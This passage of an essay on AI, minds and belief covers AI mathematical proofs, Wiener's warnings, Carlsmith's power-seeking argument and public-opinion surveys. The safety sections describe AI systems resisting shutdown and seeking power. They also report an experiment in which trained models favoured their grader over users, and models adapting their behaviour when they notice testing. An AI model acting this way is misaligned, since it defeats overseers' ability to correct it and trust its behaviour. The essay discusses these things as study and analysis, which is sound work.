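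Moshkovitz's opinion bears on the oldest objection in the debate, Ada Lovelace's claim that Babbage's engine could not originate anything. Max Newman wanted people to find out by experiment whether machines could, and he treated new mathematical methods as the sign of thought. Moshkovitz, an expert who has every reason to know the old methods and some reason to resent a new one, says that a machine has found one. Someone can still reject Newman's view of what thinking is, but a machine has now done what he asked for.

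A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In August, Claude had tried to prove it and failed, though it improved a related result (Anthropic). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported then that the problem was no closer to a solution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code that humans had ever written.

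The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers compared the statement Alpöge proved with a version that experts had vetted earlier, to confirm that it was the Riemann hypothesis. They then ran several independent checking programs on the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he repeated the work on his university's computers and found no errors.

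This proof also shows how Gödel's theorem works in practice. Lean is a formal system, so nobody can prove its consistency inside Lean. Two of the checking programs came with a proof that, assuming set theory is sound, they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers were in the position Putnam had described. They knew the result holds if a stronger system can be trusted, and they had good informal reasons to trust that system.

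AI can also help people show a system's limits from outside it. The Busy Beaver number for n is the longest that any simple computing machine with n internal states can run before it stops. Ten years ago Aaronson and a colleague showed that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle the value for 8,000 states. In October 2026 people working with AI lowered that figure to 230. This would not have surprised Lucas, who accepted that a second machine can always expose a limit of the first. His argument leaves each machine with a blind spot about itself, and Whiteley said the same of Lucas.

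These results imply that either machines have some understanding of mathematics or finding a deep and original proof does not require any. Some sceptics, including Marks, had argued that machines would fail at creative work because they lack understanding. A sceptic who accepts the second option can still hold that machines understand nothing, but can no longer use that claim to predict what machines will fail to do.

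Human understanding is limited here too, since mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet see why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein is writing a guide with AI's help, but his draft still takes thirteen of the proof's steps on trust. A Thomist would say that nobody yet has *intellectus* of this proof, the direct grasp that makes sense of the steps.

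### Clarifying a claim and moving the goalposts

When a machine does what a critic said it could not, the critic often replies that it doesn't really understand what it did. Sometimes this is a fair clarification. In 1949, before any machine had written a sonnet, Jefferson demanded that a machine write one "because of thoughts and emotions felt", so a critic who repeats that condition after reading a good machine poem has not changed the standard. Similarly, Nick Cave and Ted Chiang both accepted in advance that machine work might one day look the same as human work.

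Critics can also be right to change their minds about what a task requires. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he said that he "used to think chess required thought". Hofstadter did not believe in souls and had accused Searle of defending one, but he revised his view just as a believer might have. He had good reason to, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and its win was evidence that chess requires less general intelligence than he had supposed.

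Aaronson writes that the October 2026 results in mathematics came from OpenAI's latest internal model, which might soon be sold to ChatGPT customers, rather than from a special-purpose system. If one system can prove theorems in dozens of fields and also discuss a novel, it's hard to argue that each success only shows how little intelligence that task needed.

The clearest sign of moved goalposts is a new requirement that appears only after the machine has met the old one, such as Mind Matters' distinction between horizontal and vertical innovation, which followed the Erdős result. In October, Aaronson predicted worse reactions, with some people dismissing the solved problems as glorified puzzles and others deciding that all of mathematics had been trivial all along. He also imagined them pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis was still open, an objection that held for about six weeks.

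Lucas protected his argument in a different way. He accepted that a very complicated machine might begin to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". He set this condition in 1961, when he first made the argument, so he did not change his criteria afterwards. But it means that no machine with a mind could ever count against him, since he would no longer call it a machine. His thesis is therefore about a way of working, and readers can't use it to judge what engineers can build.

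A critic who retreats from claims about what AI can do to claims about its inner life must also give up any conclusions that depended on the earlier claims. Marks argued that AI would never replace lawyers or doctors because it lacks feeling and understanding. If a machine could do legal work as well as a lawyer, he could no longer tell lawyers that their jobs were safe, even if he still held that the machine understood nothing.

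Optimists also avoid conceding failed predictions, by extending the deadline. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years for a computer to beat the champion, yet people still call the forecast right in spirit. Simon and Newell were right about what was possible but badly underestimated how difficult it would be.

### What news about AI does to ideas of the human

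People other than critics and philosophers also revise their claims about what AI can't do. After a program beat the world's best players of the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that conversation tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested whether this reaction was general.

Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten as distinctive to humans, such as having beliefs, being moral, being spiritual and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. They then had half of a group of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Afterwards everyone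 rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

Santoro and Monin found that people who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. They call this result the "AI effect" and report nearly 5,000 participants across all the experiments.

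The researchers had also expected people to play down the shared attributes, but those who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the other participants did. Simmons's phrase "moving the goalposts" is therefore a little too strong, because it implies dropping the old requirement once a machine has met it, while these people kept it and gave more weight to other attributes. Their response was not plainly irrational either. People easily confuse what is essential to being human with what is special about humans, and news about AI is a good reason to change one's mind about what is special.

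The ten distinctive attributes are mostly matters of feeling, belief and relationship. After spending a few minutes on one article, ordinary people in the experiments shifted their emphasis from performance to the inner life, as the critics have, and they did not need a theory of the soul to do so. Some of the emphasis that believers and humanists now place on feeling over reasoning may come from this common reaction to AI and not from their particular commitments.

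Brian Christian, a writer who once played the human in a Turing test competition, hoped for a more useful response. In a passage that Jones and Bergen quote, he wrote that the contest to watch would be the one after a machine first won, when people would have to learn to be better friends, artists, teachers and parents. The AI effect could encourage this, since people who think relationships are essential may put more effort into them. But a change in ratings right after reading an article does not show that anyone put in more effort.

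Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. Anyone who repeats the experiment will also need to redo the first survey, because its list of things that AI could not do included having a sense of humour and a personality.

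## Whether a machine without a mind can be dangerous

Someone who believes that machines do not really think may conclude from this that they cannot threaten us. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued against an early form of this reasoning in a December 1959 lecture that the journal *Science* published in May 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, objected to the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Those who held it also assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener's counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which changed its own strategy by reviewing its past games and, after ten to twenty hours, could beat the man who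 had programmed it.

Wiener described a danger that comes from speed and badly stated goals. A computer may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. He compared the people in charge to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they do not sense where their limbs are. An operator may likewise have a switch that stops the machine but not find out in time that she needs it. If a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear missiles might win by the rules of the game and destroy the country it was defending. Wiener concluded that, before people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they must check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

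Neither the factory nor the missile computer needs a mind for this to happen. Wiener's other argument is weaker. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves, who he thought must often have dominated their Roman masters, and said that nothing can be both completely obedient and completely intelligent. But a slave outwits his master because he has wishes of his own, and the dispute was about whether a machine could have any.

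Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In an extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer set. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

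That last remark rests on a commitment, since Samuel treated the mechanical view of people as too absurd to need an answer, though some of his colleagues held it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article, reports Newell and Simon's opinion that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. But Wiener's warning holds even if Samuel was right about the will. The owner of the bottle factory wanted bottles, the program had no other aim, and carrying out that aim caused the harm. Turing had also pointed out that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will result, and Samuel knew this from losing at checkers to his own program.

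Samuel's other reason for confidence, Burck reports, was that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have, so people would stay in control. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. His argument is weaker now that developers train networks they only partly understand, as Leo XIV acknowledges.

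Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on an early paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener himself had seen no danger of machines with an independent will, only of machines that embodied our own stupidities. Wiener could become alarmed without giving up that view, because a fast machine that takes orders literally can carry out a stupid order very thoroughly.

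### The monkey's paw

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), whose title refers to the clay servant of Rabbi Loew of Prague. In it he retells several stories about magic, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory then comes to tell them that their son has died in an accident at work and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear a knock at the door, and use the last wish to send the ghost away. Magic, Wiener wrote, grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal.

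People usually avoid the couple's fate by checking progress as they go. Wiener thought the danger was greatest where nobody could inspect the process until it was finished, and he said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He also thought failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were not enough, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised.

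The religious material in the book supports a moral claim. Wiener proposed sorcery or simony, the buying and selling of holy things, as names for the sin of using great powers for private profit or nuclear war. He said that the claim held "whether we believe or not in God", so an atheist can accept it without the religious terms. He also described the gadget worshipper, who likes machines partly because he can blame them for decisions he does not want to answer for. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview, Wiener agreed that computers might get the upper hand and said that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

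Unlike the monkey's paw, today's chatbots are usually good at working out what a person meant. People who worry about AI now worry more that training may give a system a goal nobody asked for.

### The AI safety argument in steps

The AI safety argument is that very capable systems may pursue goals people did not intend and escape human control. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a version with six claims about the world by 2070, roughly as follows.

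1. People will be able to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will take into account what gaining power would achieve.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that sometimes would, but that look attractive to use.
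4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and do enormous damage.
5. This will go so far that humanity permanently loses control.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true. The product of these probabilities was about 5 per cent, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The argument focuses on power because power helps with almost any goal. A system whose goal is to raise a company's sales will do better with more money and computers, and worse if somebody switches it off. So it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

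Several words in the argument sound as if they describe a mind, but each has a meaning that does not involve experience. A system has a goal if it reliably steers towards some result, and it plans if it uses a model of the world to choose its actions. Deep Blue presumably had no wish to beat Kasparov, but he had to play as if it did. Carlsmith emphasises planning because people use the language of goals loosely, as when they say a microwave is "trying" to warm their food. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly treats situational awareness as a matter of what a model can do, such as say which company made it or notice that someone is testing it. These abilities do not show whether the model feels anything. None of Carlsmith's claims mentions experience or a soul, and they would be no weaker if the machine felt nothing.

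John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, disagreed. In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. But he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us on their own, because they have no beliefs, desires or motives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the idea that only a conscious AI could be a threat as a common misconception, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the question of sentience "completely irrelevant" to the danger. They seem right, because Searle showed at most that a computer would not destroy us out of desire, and viruses become resistant to medicines and kill people without having desires.

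Concluding that a machine is harmless because it has no mind requires assuming that a machine without a mind will also perform badly. Carlsmith's argument would fail at the start if a machine that understands nothing could never do research, break into computers or persuade people. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that assumption, at least for research. A lack of understanding can even add to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

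People can still challenge the argument on grounds unrelated to minds. Supporters often say that humans dominate chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine might dominate us. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can steer the development of AI. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

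### A model that sided with its grader

The evidence that models acquire unintended goals has improved since then. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two models may then behave identically even though one aims at what users want and the other at the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

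To test whether a model aims to satisfy its grader or its users and developers, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed. They trained versions of OpenAI's model o3 on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, then recorded what the models did. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may adopt it after inferring that the user likes it too, as the technical paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains. When the researchers compared versions from successive stages of one training run, the later ones followed the grader's preferences more.

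The experiment showed that ordinary training can strengthen a goal the developers did not choose. Nobody at OpenAI had meant to teach o3 to prefer its grader to its users. The researchers measured this preference from behaviour, so they did not have to decide whether o3 wants anything. The experiment does not show that a model would seize power to get a high score, because the versions tested had gone through no safety training and the researchers had set up the conflict themselves.

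Some researchers think that machine consciousness matters to safety for another reason. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends building AI that is provably not conscious. An AI that believed itself conscious might decide that its own experiences outweighed everyone else's and that it should favour AI in everything, even if that meant killing all humans. An AI with good reason to believe that it felt nothing would not reach this conclusion. The argument depends on what the machine believes about itself, so an unconscious AI that wrongly believed itself conscious would be just as dangerous. Building AI this way would also remove only one motive, and a system that resists being switched off because it has sales to make would still have that reason. Proving that a machine is not conscious would first require settling the dispute between functionalists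 and biological naturalists.

### Whether intelligence brings goodness

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be superb at all of these and aim only to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis challenges the hope, held by some people, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and do it.

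The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even making paperclips. It does not imply that a machine with such a goal is likely, and training on human writing may well make humane goals more likely. The AI safety argument depends on the thesis only to rule out the idea that a clever enough machine is bound to have good goals.

Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, may object that a superintelligence would discover moral truths just as it discovers mathematical ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that a machine that recognised moral truths might not act on them, as people often don't. To answer the second point, a realist has to hold that nobody can fully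 grasp that an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. Even then, Bostrom argued, a machine might plan brilliantly without moral insight if such insight takes a special faculty that the machine lacks.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrow skill of finding means to ends, while the fear that machines will surpass us assumes general intelligence. General intelligence would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, so a machine that had it could ask whether paperclips were worth making. This is a good objection to the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. But a system that reflects on its goals has to judge them by some standard, and that standard may also come from its training. And a machine doesn't need general wisdom to do harm. Carlsmith's list of dangerous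 abilities includes hacking and persuasion but not ethical reflection.

Natural-law thinkers, who mostly follow Aquinas, hold that people can use reason to work out what is good for a being from its nature. They also think the will inclines towards whatever the intellect sees as good, so they don't share Bostrom's view that intelligence and goals are independent. This offers little comfort about machines, because a Thomist believes that a machine has no intellect and therefore no will. Nothing in it inclines towards the good, and its only goals are those that people gave it, on purpose or by accident. Aquinas also taught that a being can be both highly intelligent and evil, since the fallen angels turned away from God through pride but kept their natural knowledge, which far exceeds ours. A Thomist who denies that machines think therefore has more reason than most of Bostrom's critics to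 accept his conclusion about them.

### When people are the danger

Other warnings concern the people who control AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV assumes, like Searle, that machines have no inner life, but he treats this as a reason to worry. He fears that institutions will hand decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems that have no compassion, mercy or hope that people can change (paragraph 102). If nobody answers for a decision, the person it excludes has nobody to argue with, and the injustice looks neutral.

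A critic could reply that human officials are often merciless, and that a program might give more second chances than they do. This would only partly answer Leo XIV's point about compassion, because he says that he means real political actions and not their appearance. It would not answer his point about responsibility, because he wants someone to be able to justify each decision, monitor it and put right the harm (paragraph 105), however lenient the program is.

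Leo XIV is also wary of "alignment", the effort to give AI human values. If the few who control AI choose the values, he writes, their moral vision will become the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems everyone uses. He therefore wants open debate about the ethics and a politics that can slow things down (paragraph 107). He objects to private ownership of data that many people helped to create, and to the exploitation of the hidden workers who keep the systems running (108 and 109). He calls the remedy "disarming" AI, by which he means ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms and rejecting the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern (110), but not rejecting technology.

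He also thinks that certain ideas about human beings are dangerous. If people come to see the human being as something to surpass, as he believes transhumanists do, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful and justify "necessary sacrifices" (paragraph 117). He says these ideas are present in some centres of technological power. This claim about motives would need evidence about particular developers, but his case for oversight does not depend on it.

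*Antiqua et Nova* discusses catastrophic risk in its passage on war, whereas the encyclical's paragraphs on responsibility and governance do not describe a machine that escapes control. *Antiqua et Nova* condemns weapons that choose and strike targets without human intervention, because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and repeats Pope Francis's call to prohibit them. It then notes that some researchers see an existential risk in machines capable of large-scale destruction. The Vatican believes this danger deserves serious attention, but considers misuse by malicious people more pressing. The same document denies that AI can think, so the Vatican evidently does not believe that a machine must think to threaten humanity.

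Some secular critics of the technology companies are much more dismissive of talk about catastrophe. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines for extruding text. They regard predictions of doom as a kind of advertising, because alarmists and enthusiasts both tell the public that AI is immensely powerful. They want people to look instead at surveillance, badly paid data work and the use of writers' and artists' work without permission. They also argue that systems which understand nothing can do much less than their makers claim. That argument is harder to maintain after the mathematics of 2026, but the harms they list do not depend on it, since a company can exploit its workers to build a system that works well.

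Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their doubts on how institutions behave. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will decide how much authority to give it. A system that took its orders as literally as the monkey's paw would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This argument works better against Wiener's stories than against the experiment on o3, because a model that aims to please its grader will do well on small tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also reports that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on ordinary security measures, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, which would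 limit the damage whatever its goals were.

### Shared measures and real conflicts

People who fear losing control of machines can support many of the same measures as people who fear those in control of the machines, though for different reasons.

| Measure | For someone who fears loss of control | For someone who fears concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight of developers | Outsiders may catch a system with unintended goals | Companies have to answer to the public |
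| Research into how systems work inside | It may show why a model behaves well, and whether it will continue to | It helps people to assign responsibility and correct errors |
| A ban on weapons that choose their own targets | It keeps machines away from the means of killing | It keeps a person responsible for each death |
| A slower pace | Researchers have more time to solve alignment | Communities have more time to take part in decisions |
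| Limiting the strongest models to a few developers | A system has fewer places to escape from | It strengthens those who are already too powerful |
| Training models to follow their developers' values | It is the main goal | It lets a few people decide what is moral |

The last two measures divide them. If researchers solved alignment completely, so that every system did exactly what its developers wanted, Carlsmith's worry would end, but Leo XIV's would remain or grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that governments are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests and not humanity's. Limiting the strongest models to a few developers raises the same difficulty. Leo XIV asks for universal access to the technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to such limits because they concentrate power. Deciding whether machines have minds would not settle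 the matter, which depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI compared with how likely they are to abuse it while they have control.

The two camps also compete for attention. Bender and Hanna believe that talk of extinction distracts the public from current harms. Experiments can test this claim about audiences.

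## What surveys and experiments show about belief and public attitudes

Popes, preachers and philosophers publish their reasons, so readers can see which of their conclusions about AI depend on their beliefs. Most people never write their reasons down, so researchers study whether belief affects their views of AI by asking large numbers of people about both and comparing the answers, or by running experiments.

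A survey can show that a belief and an attitude are correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the belief causes the attitude. Religious Americans are older on average than nonreligious ones, and older people tend to be warier of AI, so religious people could be warier even if religion had nothing to do with it. Researchers can adjust for age and anything else they measured, but not for what they left out. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different treatments at random. Nobody can randomly assign people a religion, so experimenters use smaller interventions, such as reminding half the participants about God.

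### Expecting the end of the world

AI safety arguments are about catastrophe, and many people already have beliefs about how the world will end. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) measured these beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. The psychologists developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people. It covers five beliefs: how soon the end will come, how far humans will cause it, how far God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They gave it to 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims or people with no religion. About a third expected the world to end within their lifetime.

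The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated the risk's severity, how much of it they would tolerate, and their support for extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), which dates the survey to mid-2025, these measures included spending a tenth of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

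Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who expected the world to end soon rated the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme measures. Those who expected humans to cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it gave less support to extreme measures. According to StudyFinds, beliefs about the end accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These figures are equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4, which is large for a survey of attitudes. But they cover beliefs about the end as a whole, so they don't show how much difference it makes to expect God to cause it.

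In UC Irvine's press release *Apocalypse now*, Billet contrasts a person who thinks humans are causing the apocalypse through climate change with one who thinks divine prophecy controls it. But a person can believe in both human and divine causes, and the questionnaire measures them separately. A Christian, for example, can believe both that God has fixed the end and that human wickedness will bring it on. Most participants of every religion agreed that humans have a part in what happens. Evangelicals scored high on expecting the end soon, which was associated with more support for extreme measures, and also on expecting God to cause it, which was associated with less. So we can't tell whether someone will favor such measures just from knowing that she is an evangelical.

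The survey provides little evidence about attitudes to AI. Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. That is roughly 47 from each religious group if the groups were equal in size. A correlation in a sample of 280 has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so the pattern for technology could differ considerably from the overall pattern. Support for martial law is also a poor guide to support for the measures that people worried about AI usually propose. Someone who believes the end of the world is up to God may still want the government to inspect AI companies.

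People who thought the end of the world would turn out to be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also showed more support for extreme measures against the risks, which puzzled the researchers. Both results held after adjusting for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can bear threats that distress others. That explains their tolerance better than it explains their support for extreme measures.

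The researchers did not manipulate anyone's beliefs about the end of the world, so they can't say whether those beliefs cause attitudes to risk. Alarming news about war or AI could instead lead people to think that the end is near. Evidence on how end-times belief relates to climate attitudes is mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, which describes young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as destruction.

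Expecting the end of the world is also different from expecting human extinction. Many religious accounts of the apocalypse describe an upheaval that humanity survives, as Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In July 2022 they asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The median was 15 per cent among 143 people in China who answered a similar question in February 2023, though the difference was not statistically significant. A third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with a typical estimate of 5 per cent unless many of them mean something other than extinction. A Christian who expects Christ to return soon and reign on earth, for example, might say that the world will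 end in her lifetime but put the chance of extinction at zero.

When the same researchers asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in March 2024, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Asking about a single danger will therefore make people seem more concerned about it than they are.

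Coleman and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. These participants said that extinction would deserve top priority at a median likelihood of 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the others did. This is evidence that changing what people believe about a risk need not change what they want done about it, and the same could be true of beliefs about the end of the world. The main results do not separate religious groups, so they can't show whether believers and nonbelievers differ about extinction.

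### Worry about AI

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Respondents rated on seven-point scales how religious they were and how worried they were about eight possible results of AI. These included faked photographs in an election, a robot recommending treatment for their cancer, and robots becoming conscious.

Each step up the religiosity scale was associated with 0.08 points more worry, so the most religious people were about half a point more worried than the least religious, after adjusting for gender, race, education, income, party, use of AI and several attitudes to science and innovation. Women were about a quarter of a point more worried than men. But religiosity made no detectable difference to whether people supported further development of AI or thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Religious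 people seem to have worried slightly more about particular uses of AI without wanting to hold it back.

The adjusted results do not control for age, so some of the small difference in worry could come from religious people being older. The results also average the eight worries together, so they do not show which worries account for the difference. Beliefs about the soul might explain greater worry about conscious robots, but they would be a much less likely explanation for greater worry about phone scams. None of the eight worries was about AI escaping human control.

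Surveys of students have linked religiosity to both fear of AI and trust in it. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kozak and Fel, who found strongly religious students in Poland more prone to fear AI than other students. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that students who were more religious expressed more trust in AI. Both findings could be right, because a student may fear what AI will do to society and still trust a chatbot to explain her homework.

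Polls by Christian organisations also find that Christians both worry about AI and use it. Lifeway Research, which studies American churches, found that 61 per cent of US Protestant churchgoers were worried about AI's influence on Christianity. There is no equivalent question for nonreligious people, so the figure does not show that churchgoers worry about AI more than others do. Respondents may also have had different worries in mind, such as chatbots teaching false doctrine or people staying at home with a digital pastor. Barna, another organisation that surveys American Christians, found that practising Christians use AI more than most people. The two findings are compatible because people often use technology that worries them.

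In 2025, 73 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, describes how an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash. But Zheng also writes that millions of people now use chatbots that developers present as spiritual guides or even deities. A majority can disapprove of something that a large minority does, and some people probably do it despite disapproving. Pew asked what role AI should have, so the answers are moral judgments. Someone who answered "no role" might believe that a chatbot can't understand faith, or might think that its advice would be good but should come from a human being.

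### Conscious machines

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) reported a May 2024 survey on whether AI systems have, or will have, subjective experience. They surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, which includes seeing things and feeling pleasure or pain. The public's median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that some AI system already had it and a 60 per cent chance that one would by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1 per cent and 70 per cent.

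Among the public, religiosity did not predict the year by which people thought a conscious machine was as likely as not to exist. If religious teaching about the soul shaped these expectations, religious people should have given later years. But this is a poor measure of what a firm believer in the soul would say, because some respondents had to name a year and could not answer "never". The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience. The public's median answer was 25 per cent, but the researchers did not report whether religious people gave higher figures.

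More religious members of the public gave more support to banning AI with subjective experience and to regulating it now, while more religious AI researchers gave more support to governments encouraging its development. There are simpler explanations for this difference, but religious belief may well combine with a person's work to produce it. A devout engineer might see building minds as sharing in God's creative work, much as Rosenfeld did.

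One possible explanation is chance. Dreksler and colleagues tested five characteristics, including religiosity, against fourteen statements about danger and policy, which makes seventy tests in each sample. At the usual threshold, three or four of them would look significant even if there were no real relationships. Dreksler and colleagues warn that these analyses were exploratory and that they did not correct for the number of tests. Another explanation is nationality. The AI researchers lived in many countries, and the analysis did not adjust for country. If people in more religious countries are also keener on AI, religion would seem to make researchers keener even if it had no effect on them. Only about 6 per cent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, and they may not be typical.

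Even if religion and support for bans are linked among the public, the survey does not show why. A religious person might want a ban because they believe only God should create minds, or because they worry that the machines might suffer or be dangerous. Only the first reason depends on a belief about God.

In the same survey, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. The idea is close to John Searle's view that machines without desires have no reason to turn on us. But respondents were only comparing the two kinds of AI. Someone who agreed might think that unconscious AI is harmless, or that it is extremely dangerous and conscious AI would be even worse, and people with these two views would want quite different things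 from governments.

The researchers also asked whether a machine would need subjective experience to do various jobs at least as well as a skilled human. The table gives the percentage who said yes, leaving out those who answered "I don't know".

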